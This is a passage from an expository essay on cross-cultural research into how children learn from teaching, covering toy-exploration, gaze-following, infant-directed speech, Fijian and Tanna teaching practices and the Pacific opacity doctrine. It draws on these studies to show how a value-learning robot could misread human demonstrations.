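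Suppose a toy has four parts, and a child thinks it equally likely that only the purple tab works or that the purple tab and one other part work. She sees an adult press the purple tab, which beeps. If the adult bumped into a part at random, he had a one in four chance of hitting the purple tab in either case, so the child's odds stay even. If the adult is a teacher who knows the toy and shows everything it does, he would stop after the purple tab only if nothing else worked, so the child can be certain that there is no second function. If the child thinks that teachers leave out a second function one time in ten, her confidence falls to 10/11, or about 91%.

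A child who assumes that a teacher has shown everything a toy does will miss whatever the teacher left out. Children seem to limit this risk by keeping track of who teaches well. *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration* (Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which children rated a teacher lower for showing only one of a toy's four functions. When the same teacher then showed them one function of a new toy, they explored it more widely than children whose teacher had shown every function of the first toy.

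Ostensive cues do not guarantee pedagogical sampling. If a teacher looks at a child and speaks to her throughout a demonstration but has to stop early, the child can conclude nothing from what the teacher had not yet shown. Shneidman and colleagues used this case in their first experiment.

### The experiment with American two-year-olds

Earlier research had found that American children aged four to six explored a toy less after a lesson. Shneidman and colleagues repeated it with 59 two-year-olds at a children's museum, who were probably too young to have had much schooling. The toy was a felt pyramid with four hidden functions: one tab beeped, another buzzed, and two flaps hid a mirror and an embroidered duck. The experimenter demonstrated only the beep, twice, in one of three ways:

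- **Teaching:** she told the child she would show how her toy worked, and looked back and forth between the toy and the child as she pressed the tab.
- **Interruption:** she did almost exactly the same, but then exclaimed that she had forgotten to write something down.
- **Accident:** she said she had found the toy and did not know how it worked, set off the beep as if by accident, and pressed the tab again.

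She then left the child to play. Children spent 66% of their playtime on the beeper after teaching, 48% after the interruption and 47% after the accident. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because it contained the same eye contact and friendly talk as the complete one, so those cues alone cannot explain why children explored less after a complete lesson.

Perhaps the interruption and the accident were surprising and made children more curious than usual. To check, Shneidman and colleagues gave the toy to 18 more children without demonstrating anything. Only two of them discovered the beep, so time on the beeper was no use as a measure. The researchers instead counted how many of 15 listed actions, such as pulling a tab or lifting a flap, each child tried. Children tried fewer after teaching than in any other condition, including the one without a demonstration. This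 suggests that teaching narrowed their play. (The researchers tested this last group in 2015, roughly three to five years after the others.)

The children may have concluded that the toy did nothing else, that beeping was the most enjoyable thing it did, or that they were supposed to play with it only by making it beep. Older American children appear to conclude that the toy does nothing else, but Shneidman and colleagues could not tell which conclusion the two-year-olds drew. The distinction matters for a value-learning system because it would have to record the first conclusion as a fact about the toy, the second as a preference and the third as a rule.

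### Five Mayan villages

The American two-year-olds had probably received little schooling, but many must have had plenty of informal teaching at home. In their second experiment, Shneidman and colleagues therefore compared 30 children from a large American city with 36 Yucatec Mayan children from five villages of about 100 to 900 people in southeastern Mexico. The children were between two and three and a half years old.

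Yucatec Mayan parents tend to think that children develop with little outside help, and expect them to learn by watching adults work. The two groups differed in other ways too. The Mayan mothers had spent an average of 5.6 years in school, compared with 17.2 for the American mothers, and the Mayan children had an average of 2.6 siblings, compared with 0.5.

The experimenter, who spoke Maya or Spanish with the Mayan children, taught about half of each group how to make the toy beep. With the others, her phone rang as she went to fetch the toy. She pressed the tab twice while talking to the caller, without looking at or speaking to the child.

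In both communities, children spent a larger share of their playtime on the beeper after teaching than after the phone call. They also tried fewer different actions. Mayan children averaged 4.2 after teaching and 5.4 after the phone call, while American children averaged 2.9 and 5.5. Shneidman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the effect of teaching. The American children spent a larger share of their time on the beeper overall, but this difference was no longer significant when the analysis excluded six Mayan children who never operated it.

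The experiment included so few children that it could easily have missed a real difference between the communities in the effect of teaching. Teaching reduced the number of actions by 2.6 among the American children and by 1.2 among the Mayan children, a gap of 1.4. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval for this gap of about −1.2 to 4.0. The data are therefore consistent with either an equal effect in both communities or a much stronger one in the American city.

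The experiment had no group that played without a demonstration, so the groups may have differed because the phone call widened children's play, rather than because the lesson narrowed it. Shneidman and colleagues think this unlikely, given their results at the museum. The phone call also removed the eye contact, the friendly speech and the intention to teach at once. Only the American children at the museum experienced the interrupted lesson, the condition that separates ostensive cues from pedagogical sampling, so the Mayan children may have responded to being addressed without reasoning about what the teacher would have shown them.

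After teaching, the older half of the Mayan children spent 85% of their playtime on the beeper and the younger half 49%, while the American children showed no such trend with age. Adults and older children talk to Mayan children more as they grow up, so the children may learn from experience to treat a lesson as complete. However, only 17 Mayan children were in the teaching condition, eight or nine in each half, and the researchers did not measure how much teaching each child had received. They describe the finding as preliminary.

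### Copying at eighteen months

A study of younger children seems at first to contradict the toy experiment. *Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age* (Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward, 2016) reports an experiment with infants in a Yucatec Mayan village and an American city. On one day an adult taught each infant to use some new objects, and on another day the infant watched adults use different ones. The researchers recorded how much the infants imitated.

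The Mayan infants imitated just as much after watching as after direct teaching, though they imitated more on their second visit than on their first. The American infants also imitated about equally in the two conditions, but those who were taught on their first visit imitated more overall than those who only watched. Being taught first may have led them to treat the second visit as a lesson too, or the two groups may have differed by chance.

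Based on the findings, Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward question whether direct teaching has automatic or universal value for infants. Earlier studies had found that 18-month-olds imitated more when an adult addressed them, but all of those infants came from communities where direct teaching is common.

Age may explain part of the contrast with the toy experiment. *Why Do Child-Directed Interactions Support Imitative Learning in Young Children?* summarizes earlier experiments in which an adult turned on a light with her head. Eighteen-month-olds were more likely to copy this odd method if the adult had engaged with them directly. By age two, children copied new actions as faithfully from adults who ignored them as from adults who engaged with them.

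The two studies also measured different inferences. Children who imitate an action have concluded that it is worth repeating, while children who stop exploring have concluded that nothing else is worth trying. A child can learn by watching an adult go about her own business and still reasonably think that the adult didn't show everything there was to learn. Mayan children could therefore imitate equally in both conditions at 18 months and narrow their play only after a lesson at two or three. No study has followed the same Mayan children across both ages and tasks, so this remains a conjecture.

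A demonstration that nobody intended as a lesson can still give a machine good evidence of how to do something, but only weak evidence that people don't want it done another way.

### Following a gaze in Vanuatu

Younger infants cannot show what they infer from a toy, but researchers can measure where they look. Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, showed six-month-olds in Britain videos of a woman turning towards one of two objects. The infants followed her gaze if she first addressed them with an ostensive cue, such as infant-directed speech, but not if they heard speech in the tone adults use with each other.

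Hernik and Broesch (2019), in *Infant gaze following depends on communicative signals*, repeated the test on Tanna, an island in the Pacific country of Vanuatu, where parents interact with babies face to face less often than Western parents do. They used a portable eye tracker to test 22 infants aged five to seven months in 18 houses and kitchens. In each video, the infants heard the word for "hello" in Lenakel, the local language, in one of the two tones of voice. A local woman then turned to look at one of two objects.

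After infant-directed speech, the infants looked longer and more often at the object the woman was looking at than at the other. After adult-directed speech, they showed no reliable preference. This matches the British pattern, but the evidence is fairly weak. In both conditions, the infants' first look went to the correct object no more often than expected by chance, although Swedish five-month-olds had shown the same combination of results. Infants also spent only 7% to 8% of the five-second viewing period looking at either object.

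The theory predicts a difference between the two tones of voice, but whether the observed difference was statistically significant depended on the choice of test. It was significant in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.030 for looking time and 0.044 for the number of looks). A two-tailed test would have doubled these values, putting both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hernik and Broesch had reason to predict the direction because earlier studies had found either the same difference or none, but they ask for more research before generalizing.

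Researchers also dispute whether infants in such experiments are responding to communication at all. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) found that six-month-olds followed a woman's gaze after she looked them in the eye, but also after she shivered while looking down, which attracts attention but isn't addressed to anyone. The Vanuatu study avoids part of this objection because its two sets of videos looked the same and differed only in the greeting. The infants also watched the woman's head turn for about as long in both conditions. Still, if infants follow a gaze after anything that catches their attention, gaze following is not good evidence that they know someone is teaching them.

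### Infant-directed speech at six African sites

Natural pedagogy also requires infants to notice infant-directed speech. Tsui, Carstensen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Variation in Infants’ Preference for Infant-directed Speech*, tested this with 200 infants, on average ten months old, in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. Each infant sat in front of a coloured checkerboard while a recording played. The recording stopped if the infant looked away for two seconds, so longer looking counted as a preference for the recording.

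Infants looked about 6% longer during infant-directed speech, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 10%. The preference did not reliably change with age or with the main caregiver's years of schooling. The recordings were of North American mothers speaking English, so they were at least somewhat unfamiliar to all of the infants. Local voices might have produced a stronger preference.

Tsui and colleagues compared these infants with earlier samples from Germany, Italy, New Zealand, Turkey and the United Kingdom, tested with the same method. The estimated difference was zero, give or take about 6%, which is as large as the preference itself. The study is therefore better evidence that African infants have the preference than that it is equally strong everywhere. Whether they have it at all is still somewhat uncertain, because another way of combining the six sites gave a confidence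 interval that included zero. The measurements were also noisy, and the sites and families were not a random sample.

Infants can enjoy a tone of voice without treating a demonstration as a complete lesson. Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, points out that infants might prefer infant-directed speech simply because their hearing matures first for high sounds. Infants also like partners who respond to them, which Csibra and Gergely regard as a way of finding teachers. But newly hatched quail chicks, which are not taught, are similarly drawn to a mother's call that has answered their own cries. Heyes argues that evolution gave infants general tendencies to bond and to learn from others, and that ordinary learning within a culture turns these into receptivity to teaching.

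Similar results in different communities are consistent with both Heyes's view and natural pedagogy. Parents on Tanna interact face to face with babies less often than Western parents do, but even this exposure may be enough for an infant to learn what a greeting means. If Heyes is right that children learn to respond to ostensive cues, we should expect larger differences in their responses wherever early experience differs more than it did in these studies.

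### The same process with different accuracy

A much larger study shows how a shared ability can look like a cultural difference. Bohn, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *A universal of human social cognition*, tested 1,377 children, most of them between three and eight years old, in 17 communities on five continents. In a touchscreen game, a balloon fell behind a hedge while a cartoon character watched it. The children could see only the character's eyes and had to touch where they thought the balloon had landed.

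In Bohn and colleagues' model, children estimate a line from the character's eyes to the balloon, with some error. The errors should grow as the balloon lands further to the side, just as a torch beam spreads out when it hits a floor at an angle. This pattern appeared in all 17 communities, and in each one the model explained the data far better than models based on random guessing or a habit of touching the middle of the screen.

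Average accuracy differed between communities, but individuals within each community differed more. Across communities, average accuracy was strongly correlated with the proportion of children who had access to a touchscreen (0.90). None of the children from the BaYaka and Bandongo communities in the Republic of the Congo had access, compared with over 90% in most of the city samples. Lower average scores may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with tablets rather than difficulty reading a gaze.

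This model has a number for how precisely each child estimates the line, similar to β in the choice rule. The same equation worked everywhere, but the number varied, partly because of the device. A value-learning system that collected choices on a screen could have the same problem. It might mistake clumsy tapping for weak preferences, or assign a whole community a low β that would no longer apply once people could answer aloud.

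### From pupils to users

In the toy experiment, Mayan and American toddlers learned from a researcher who followed a script. Users of a value-learning system are the teachers, and the machine has to interpret what they do, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about users. Adults who expect learners to treat a lesson as complete have a reason to make it complete, but the experiment could not test whether they do because the demonstration was scripted.

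Toddlers in both communities narrowed their play after an adult had looked at them and spoken to them, so a household robot might reasonably treat eye contact or direct speech as a sign that someone is teaching it rather than going about ordinary activity. It should be more careful about drawing conclusions when nobody addresses it, especially in communities where adults expect learners to watch.

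An invented example shows why. Suppose in each of two towns, half of all demonstrations are lessons, and people address the robot in 10% of the demonstrations that are not. In the first town they address it in 90% of lessons, but in the second they do so in only 30%, because people there teach mostly by letting others watch. When someone addresses the robot, the probability that she is teaching is 90% in the first town and 75% in the second, so the cue is useful in both. When she doesn't address it, the probability is 10% in the first town but 44% in the second.

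A robot built for the first town would therefore overlook many lessons in the second. If a grandmother there silently put the good cups on the top shelf, expecting the robot to notice that they belong nowhere else, the robot would conclude only that the top shelf was one acceptable place. A robot that treated every demonstration as a lesson would make the opposite mistake. If someone put cups on one shelf while talking on the phone, it would refuse to use the others. To choose between these robots, a designer would need to know how adults in each community behave when they want someone to learn.

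## How adults and children teach in Vanuatu, Fiji, China and the United States

Anthropologists and psychologists disagree about whether people everywhere teach. In *Teaching*, Lancy argues that teaching has been very rare across history and cultures, and spread with modern economies. He has reviewed anthropologists' reports on particular communities four times. Each time he concluded that parents seldom teach, and that what little they teach does not match the skills people need to survive. Some parents consider teaching harmful. Children learn anyway, because they are keen to watch, imitate, play and help. Lancy makes an exception for subjects such as mathematics, which he thinks evolution has not equipped children to pick up by themselves.

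He also doubts the theory of natural pedagogy because many parents rarely give the cues it relies on. Nso mothers in Cameroon blow into their babies' eyes during nursing so that the babies look away and attend to others. In many societies mothers carry infants on their bodies or facing outwards, which leaves little opportunity for eye contact. The experiments in the previous section tested how infants respond to such cues, so they don't show how often parents give them.

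In *How to learn about teaching*, Kline reads the ethnographic record differently. She defines teaching as behaviour that evolved to help others learn, which need not involve words, a classroom or even a conscious intention. She distinguishes five types of teaching by the obstacle to learning that each addresses, and illustrates them with examples from her fieldwork in Fiji.

| Type | What the teacher does | Example from Fiji |
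|---|---|---|
| Social tolerance | Lets a learner watch closely and get in the way | Women pause their cooking while children put their hands in the bowls |
| Opportunity provisioning | Makes a difficult or dangerous task possible to practise | An uncle lends his strength so that a four-year-old can draw water from a well |
| Stimulus or local enhancement | Draws the learner's attention to something | Adults point at a dolphin or a palm leaf |
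| Evaluative feedback | Encourages or discourages what the learner does | Adults scold a toddler for touching someone's head, which is taboo |
| Direct active teaching | Conveys information by explaining or demonstrating | A father explains to his eight-year-old daughter how to remove a turtle's intestine |

Much of the dispute is about definition. In an earlier review, Lancy and a colleague looked for teaching by explanation and knew of only three examples in the literature on non-Western societies. They did not count a Warao father in South America who corrects his son's hand, using few words, as the boy learns to shape a canoe. Kline counts this as direct active teaching. She agrees that Western-style lessons are rare across cultures and concedes that nobody has shown systematically that people teach in every society. The remaining disagreement is about facts, such as how often parents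 point things out to infants or speak to them in a special voice.

Teaching in Kline's broad sense is not enough for the pedagogic robot in the grid game, which relies on people choosing their actions to inform it. A cook who lets a child poke at the dough has helped the child learn, but she has not chosen her movements to inform anyone, so the child can conclude nothing from what she leaves out. People might therefore teach everywhere in Kline's sense and still rarely do what pedagogical sampling assumes.

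### One puzzle in Texas and on Tanna

Clegg, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching through collaboration*, gave the same puzzle to caregivers and children in Austin, Texas, and on Tanna, the island in Vanuatu where other researchers had studied how infants follow a gaze. Each pair had to arrange plastic shapes to match the figures on two cards. A research assistant told them that this was not a test and to act as they normally would when playing a game together.

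The researchers recruited 80 caregiver-child pairs at a children's museum in Austin and 48 around Tanna, and analysed 125 of the 128. The children were aged three to six in Austin and three to eight on Tanna. About 95% of the Austin caregivers had some college experience. On Tanna, 22% of caregivers had never been to school and 45% had gone no further than primary school.

Coders split the videos into ten-second segments. For each one, they noted who was doing the work and how the caregiver was helping. The table shows the average percentage of segments.

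| | Austin | Tanna |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver directs the child's work | 53 | 28 |
| Child works without direction | 29 | 19 |
| Both work on the same part | 14 | 28 |
| Caregiver works, child watches | 4 | 20 |
| Caregiver points | 39 | 36 |
| Caregiver tells the child to do something | 37 | 44 |
| Caregiver hands over pieces or otherwise eases the task | 35 | 7 |
| Caregiver praises or affirms | 33 | 4 |
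| Caregiver prompts the child to think about a present or future step | 32 | 2 |

Caregivers on Tanna pointed and gave instructions about as often as those in Austin, and neither difference was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that adults without much schooling leave children to work everything out alone. But a puzzle from a visiting researcher may feel like schoolwork, leading caregivers to instruct more than they would in daily life.

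The study did not separately code demonstrating a step or guiding a child's hands. The closest measures are the segments in which the caregiver worked while the child watched, and those in which she made the task easier, for example by handing over a piece. Pairs worked on separate parts at the same time in only 1% of segments, but on Tanna they did divide the work by difficulty. When the pair was picking out shapes, the easier step, caregivers there directed the child in 44% of segments and did the work themselves while the child watched in 7%. When the pair was fitting the shapes together, caregivers directed the child in 16% of segments and did the work themselves in 30%. Caregivers in Austin also directed less on the harder step (49% of segments, down from 64%), but they hardly ever took over.

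Schooling could explain the difference between Tanna and Austin, but the evidence is mixed. Lancy describes recordings of mothers with three-month-old babies in Caracas and Chicago. The mothers addressed anywhere from no words to 6,000 to their babies, and the education of the mother and grandmother accounted for the range. In the puzzle study, though, a caregiver's education did not predict her style within either place. Nearly all the Austin caregivers had been to college, so an effect of schooling would have been hard to detect there, but education varied more on Tanna. Austin and Tanna also differ in wealth, work and family life. The coding adds some uncertainty too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between coders was 0.69 for Tanna and only 0.52 for Austin.

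A machine that learns from praise would have received a signal in a third of the Austin segments and almost none of the Tanna ones. If its designers had tuned it in Austin to treat a lack of praise as mild disapproval, it would wrongly register disapproval from caregivers in nearly every Tanna segment.

### Watching someone work

Clegg and colleagues consider it plausible that a caregiver on Tanna who took over the puzzle was showing the child how to do the hard part, but also that she just wanted to finish. It was hard to tell which from caregivers' behaviour. In the segments where they worked and the child watched, they gave an instruction 24% of the time and pointed 14% of the time, so in at least 62% of the segments they did neither. In Austin, caregivers gave an instruction in 48% of such segments and pointed in 37%, but they took over so rarely that these estimates rest on little data.

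A robot in the child's place would see an adult quickly fitting shapes together in silence. If it mistook this ordinary work for a lesson, it might wrongly rule out other ways of building the figure, which was the worse kind of mistake in the grid game. That risk matters more where silent work makes up a larger share of what a learner sees.

The psychologist Barbara Rogoff has studied communities where this is the normal way to learn. She and Ruth Paradise describe learning by observing and pitching in, where the purpose of the activity is to get a job done and the learner is responsible for paying attention and joining in when able. Clegg and colleagues cite an experiment by Rogoff and Pablo Chavajay in which Mayan mothers in Guatemala built a three-dimensional puzzle with children. Mothers with little schooling tended to work on the same part as the children, while mothers with more schooling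 tended to direct them. Because both groups were Mayan, this is better evidence for an effect of schooling than a comparison between Texas and Tanna, although mothers with more schooling may differ in other ways too.

A robot could copy these children and pitch in. If it added a piece and the adult took it out again, the robot would have learned something that watching could not tell it. If the adult left the piece alone, the robot might infer approval, but this would be a mistake in a place where adults put up with learners who get in the way. When Kline recorded children's physical intrusions into other people's activities in Fiji, adults tolerated every one. If adults respond in the same way to help and to hindrance, their silence carries no information about which of the two they have just received. (They may be less patient with a machine than with a child.)

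### What Fijian villagers describe as teaching

In *Teaching and the Life History of Cultural Transmission in Fijian Villages*, Kline, Boyd and Henrich (2013) asked villagers on Yasawa Island how children learn. The answers depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked 72 adults a general question about how children learn important skills, teaching made up 17.8% of the ways of learning they mentioned, behind seeing (33.6%) and imitating (22.7%).

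In a later interview, the researchers asked 44 adults about eight skills, including farming, weaving mats and piloting a boat. This time teaching accounted for 42.6% of the answers on average, almost the same as seeing (43.3%). Teaching's share ranged from 21.4% for piloting a boat to 66.6% for weaving. The figure for each skill is rough because it is based on between nine and 17 answers.

An anthropologist who asked only in general how Fijian children learn could honestly report that they learn mainly by watching, but would miss differences between skills. A designer who sent out a questionnaire asking whether people teach would miss them too. Skills that villagers considered more important for success were taught more often, which suggests that a single rate of teaching for a whole community would mislead a robot about particular tasks.

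The researchers also asked what parents must teach their children directly. Of the 44 adults, 42 named the customs of the people of the land, meaning ritual traditions and respectful behaviour. Nobody named any of the eight skills. This may be the study's most useful answer for value learning, because customs are closer than mat weaving to what a value-learning system is meant to learn. If villagers behave as they say, they might teach a robot about respect explicitly but leave it to learn housework by watching.

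Interviews record what people believe about teaching, which may differ from what they do. For her dissertation, *Cultural Transmission in the Real World*, Kline followed young children in Fiji and recorded how others behaved towards them. She found that people did teach the children, more often in ways that required little effort than in demanding ones. In *Teach*, Kline (2017) later compared this kind of observation with records of how villagers spent their time. The results from her method agreed better with the villagers' own view that teaching plays a part in children's learning. These findings all come from one island, and Davis et al. (2021) note that much of the published cross-cultural evidence consists of such separate studies of single populations, which makes general trends hard to establish.

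### Lessons in how a task is arranged

The uncle at the well taught without demonstrating anything. His nephew apparently already knew how to fetch water with a bucket and rope but was too weak to do it, so the uncle supplied the strength. Working together took far longer and spilled much more water than if the uncle had done the job alone.

A system built on the assumption that the uncle is only trying to fetch water would misinterpret his choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he brings home ten litres alone and six with the boy, and that the system values each litre at one unit. Under the choice rule with β set to 1, he should take the boy on about 2% of trips. If he actually takes him on 27%, the system can fit this by lowering β to 0.25, which treats him as careless about water. But he would take the boy just as often if β were 1 and he valued the boy's practice as much as three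 litres. Without a term for the learner's progress, the system will mistake his teaching for carelessness. If it then uses the low β elsewhere, it will also give too little weight to his other choices.

The robot may be the learner. Someone who gives it only the carrots to peel may be starting it on an easy job, and may intend to hand over the rest of the cooking later. If the robot concludes that she only ever wants it to peel carrots, it won't move on to other tasks.

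Adults may give a child a task to teach a skill, but Kline points out that they also assign chores simply because the household needs the work. One sign of teaching is that the tasks become harder as the learner improves. A robot could look for this pattern over several weeks but could not detect it in a single afternoon.

### Steps that nobody explains

Children who learn by watching have reason to copy closely, since they may have no one to tell them which steps matter. Clegg and colleagues cite earlier research in which primary-school children on Tanna copied an adult's behaviour more faithfully than American children did. Adults and children on Tanna also expect children to copy closely without being told to. Infants elsewhere have also copied an adult closely, turning on a light with their heads after she did.

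Children who copy needless steps may later teach them to others. Kline met a woman in Fiji who had learned weaving by taking turns with her mother on the same piece, and who taught her adopted daughters the same way. The woman's mother said she had learned this way too, so the method had lasted four generations. A needless movement could last as long, and the most recent learners might not know why they make it.

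Suppose a woman taps the lid of a teapot before pouring. A robot watches her make tea three times, and she taps each time. The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that a tap is worth one unit to her or that it takes her one unit of effort. The calculation is the same as for the three river walks, so with β at 1 the odds reach about 20 to 1 that she values tapping.

Now suppose half of all tea-makers tap out of habit, because they learned to make tea that way, and would do so under either hypothesis. After the same three taps, the odds are then only about 4 to 3. Even if just one tea-maker in ten taps out of habit, the odds are about 4 to 1, down from 20 to 1. A robot that ignores habit will treat the unexplained step as something she values for itself, and may keep tapping lids for her when she would rather have her tea sooner.

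Leaving out the tap is also risky, because it might be a mark of respect to a guest. The Fijian parents who insisted on teaching customs would presumably object to a robot that dropped such gestures to save time. Watching more people make tea would not show whether the tap matters if they all learned from the same grandmother. Asking them might help, but someone who copied the tap as a child may be able to say only that this is how people make tea.

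### Children as teachers in China and the United States

Formal schooling does not produce a single style of teaching either. *The development of children's teaching varies by cultural input* (2025) compared 146 children aged three to seven from three settings: 52 from a preschool and a science museum in the United States, 49 from a traditional preschool in Beijing, and 45 from a Beijing preschool that promoted teaching described in the study as "westernized".

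Each child learned a simple game in which a player had to put a red piece, not a black one, inside a red square on a board. The child then watched three puppets play. One played correctly, one put the wrong piece in the right place, and one got both the piece and the place wrong. The child said how much each puppet understood and then taught the two that had made mistakes.

Nearly all the children demonstrated the game. The researchers also recorded whether they explained it in words (verbal teaching), whether they contrasted right with wrong moves, and whether they matched the information they gave each puppet to its mistakes (contingent teaching). After allowing for age, children from the traditional preschool had about half the odds of teaching verbally that American children had. The difference in verbal teaching between the two Beijing preschools was almost as large but fell just short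 of statistical significance (p = 0.050). Children from the traditional preschool also had about half the odds of teaching contingently that children in either of the other two groups had. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they contrasted right and wrong moves.

In all three settings, children were about equally good at judging which puppets understood the game. Those who were better at this, which the researchers call knowledge attribution, were more likely to use each of the three strategies, whatever their age or preschool. Failure to notice a learner's mistakes therefore seems unlikely to explain why children at the traditional preschool taught less contingently. They may have had a different idea of how a teacher responds to mistakes. Their own teachers reported using whole-class, teacher-directed instruction every day, while the American teachers said they rarely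 used it.

This explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are limited. Only eight teachers completed the questionnaire, and each Chinese group came from a single preschool, so any peculiarity of that school could look like an effect of its teaching philosophy. The researchers also tested one Beijing group in 2015 and the other in 2017. They dropped a statistical model that accounted for each child having taught twice because it fitted poorly, and the simpler model they used may overstate how certain the results are. The comparison within Beijing is still valuable because a system that used one model of human behavior for all of China would have treated both preschools alike.

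Suppose a robot wrongly picks the black piece but puts it in the right place, and its teacher tells it both which piece to use and where to put it. If the robot assumes that teachers mention only mistakes, it will conclude that the place was wrong too. But a teacher who always repeats the full rule would have said the same thing whatever the robot had done. The robot could test this by playing one round correctly and checking whether the teacher repeats the full rule.

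### People from different countries as teachers of robots

Few studies compare how people from different countries teach the same robot. Perhaps the closest is Fischer and Depka Prondzinska (2020), who used robots to study how speakers of Danish, German and Polish give feedback. They found that the strategies people chose differed systematically between the languages. Given such differences within Europe, designers should be wary of assuming that a given phrase expresses the same degree of approval everywhere.

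Gestures may also vary between cultures. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (2016) found that people commonly nodded and smiled when confirming what a robot had learned, and frowned and shook their heads when it was wrong. Some gave hardly any feedback, and one gave signals that did not match what was happening. According to the paper, the meaning of a nod or headshake may depend on a person's cultural background, but it leaves this for later research.

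Other studies vary something other than the teachers' culture, or recruit people in ways that hide cultural differences. In *Human to Robot Demonstrations of Routine Home Tasks*, people taught a humanoid robot to set a table in Japanese and in Western style, so only the culture of the task varied. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) recruited 150 people online to teach a virtual robot, and accepted only fluent English speakers. It also required them to state their intention at every step, which makes it clear when someone is teaching but rules out observing a silent lesson.

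*My Telepresence, My Culture?* (2018) recruited 774 people in the United States and India for an online study of how close they steer a remote-controlled robot to another person. Researchers could use a similar design to ask people in several countries to teach a simulated robot, with and without being told that it is learning.

Such a study would also have to control how the robot behaves, because teachers respond to their pupils. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, found that a robot's feedback changed the way people demonstrated actions to it. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, found that people's teaching can improve when a robot indicates its estimate of the correct next action, which in one experiment it did by looking towards it. A robot's feedback could therefore prompt people to teach when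 they would otherwise just have done the task. But a glance may have less effect on someone who is busy working and expects the learner to watch.

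## Pacific communities that avoid speaking of other people's intentions

In parts of the Pacific, a robot that cannot tell what a busy person is trying to do might get no answer if it asks someone who knows her. *Mind* (Luhrmann, 2021), a survey of how anthropologists study ideas about mental life, describes fieldworkers who asked whether an absent woman was walking to the store or visiting her parents. People replied that only she knew.

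Ethnographers have reported from many Pacific societies the view that one cannot or should not claim to know another's mind. The anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey drew attention to this view in 2008, and it has become known as the opacity doctrine. It is an example of a mind-reading norm, a community's rule about when people may state, guess at or weigh another person's thoughts. Ethnographers have found the doctrine in Samoa, in Fiji, on Yap in Micronesia and among several peoples of Papua New Guinea, and have reported similar views from some Mayan and Inuit communities.

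Duranti (2014), who collected his data in Samoa in 1978 and 1979, argues that Samoans tend to interpret an action by its social effects rather than by looking into the mind of the person who did it. Mayer (2012), in *Opacity of other minds, empathy and ‘mindreading’ in Samoa*, retells one of Duranti's cases. A man named Loa announced that a member of parliament would visit. The politician never came, and another man accused Loa over the announcement, although Loa could hardly have controlled whether he came. According to Duranti, a Samoan speaker does not take back the meaning of his words by saying he didn't mean them.

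The doctrine could mean at least four things, each of which would call for a different change to a machine's human model:

- People cannot work out what others intend.
- They work it out but do not say so.
- They think it improper even to guess.
- They give intentions less weight when they judge what someone has done.

In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) similarly distinguish between people who cannot, should not or will not consider mental states. The evidence is much stronger for some of the four claims than for others.

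### Whether people can work out what others think

Psychologists often test children's understanding of other minds with a false-belief task. One person hides a toy and leaves the room, and another person moves it while she is away. The child must then say where the first person will look for the toy. To answer correctly, the child must realise that this person still believes the toy is in the old place. Western children usually learn to do this between the ages of three and five.

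Mayer gave a version of the false-belief task to 288 Samoan children aged three to 14. One child hid a toy insect under one of three cups and went outside. A classmate moved it as a trick, then had to point to the cup where the first child would look. Only 31% of five-year-olds chose correctly, compared with 55% of eight-year-olds and 68% of those aged 12 to 14.

Mayer suspected a translation problem. The Samoan verb *su'e* means "look for", but some Samoans told him it could also mean "find". A child who understood the question as "Where will she find the toy?" would be right to point to its new location. He therefore asked another 55 children, aged four to eight, which cup the classmate would touch first. Only 20 answered correctly, while 17 of 18 German children aged four to six passed the same version. So the verb alone doesn't explain the low scores.

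The opacity doctrine may not explain them either. People on Yap also say that minds are opaque, yet in a study Mayer cites, 22 of 26 five-year-olds there passed a different false-belief task. He also cites Callaghan and colleagues, who used a task very similar to his in Samoa and found 13 of 18 five-year-olds passed. In their version the child had to predict what an adult would do, which may suit Samoan children better because they learn early to attend to what adults want.

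Another of Mayer's experiments shows how the test situation can lead children to answer wrongly. He pointed to one of two boxes and told a child to give him the pencil inside. In the control condition, he had watched an assistant swap the pencils, so he clearly wanted the one he was pointing at. When the assistant asked which pencil he wanted, ten of 31 Samoan children still chose the wrong one, although nobody in this condition held a false belief.

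In the other condition, Mayer had not seen the swap, so the pencil he wanted was no longer in the box he pointed to. When he demanded it, every Samoan child and all but one of the German children followed his pointing and gave him the wrong pencil. Mayer notes that they did this even when they knew which one he wanted. A machine that learned from their behaviour alone would wrongly infer that none of these children had understood him.

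Luhrmann reports that children in the South Pacific tend to pass false-belief tasks later than American children, and that some adults never pass. But she also cites research, including a study in Vanuatu, in which children from societies that value opacity were much quicker than American children to learn that people can have feelings they do not show. This suggests that the delay does not reflect a general inability to think about other minds. Children may first learn what is most useful in their community.

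Duranti (2017), in *In and out of intersubjective attunement*, regards a more basic ability, awareness of what others can see, as a foundation of social life everywhere. For example, we know we can hide a flower from someone walking towards us by holding it behind our back. People need not be able to put this awareness into words. Duranti is less willing to assume that every culture has a concept matching the English word "intention".

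### What people say, and what they think it proper to guess

The Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea say that nobody can know another's mind. Rumsey's *Intersubjectivity, deception and the 'opacity of other minds'* examines what they mean by this. As Barrett and Saxe summarize his findings, Ku Waru parents and young children mention specific beliefs and desires much less often than comparable North American parents and children, but are much more likely to talk about lying and deceit. In legal disputes, people almost never attribute a particular thought to someone else, and they argue that only God could know why a person did wrong.

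Warning a child about liars requires some idea that what people say may differ from what they think. Rumsey concludes that the doctrine that other people's thoughts can't be known makes people sceptical of what others say about their own intentions. On this reading, "you can't know what he thinks" is more a warning not to trust what he says than an admission of ignorance.

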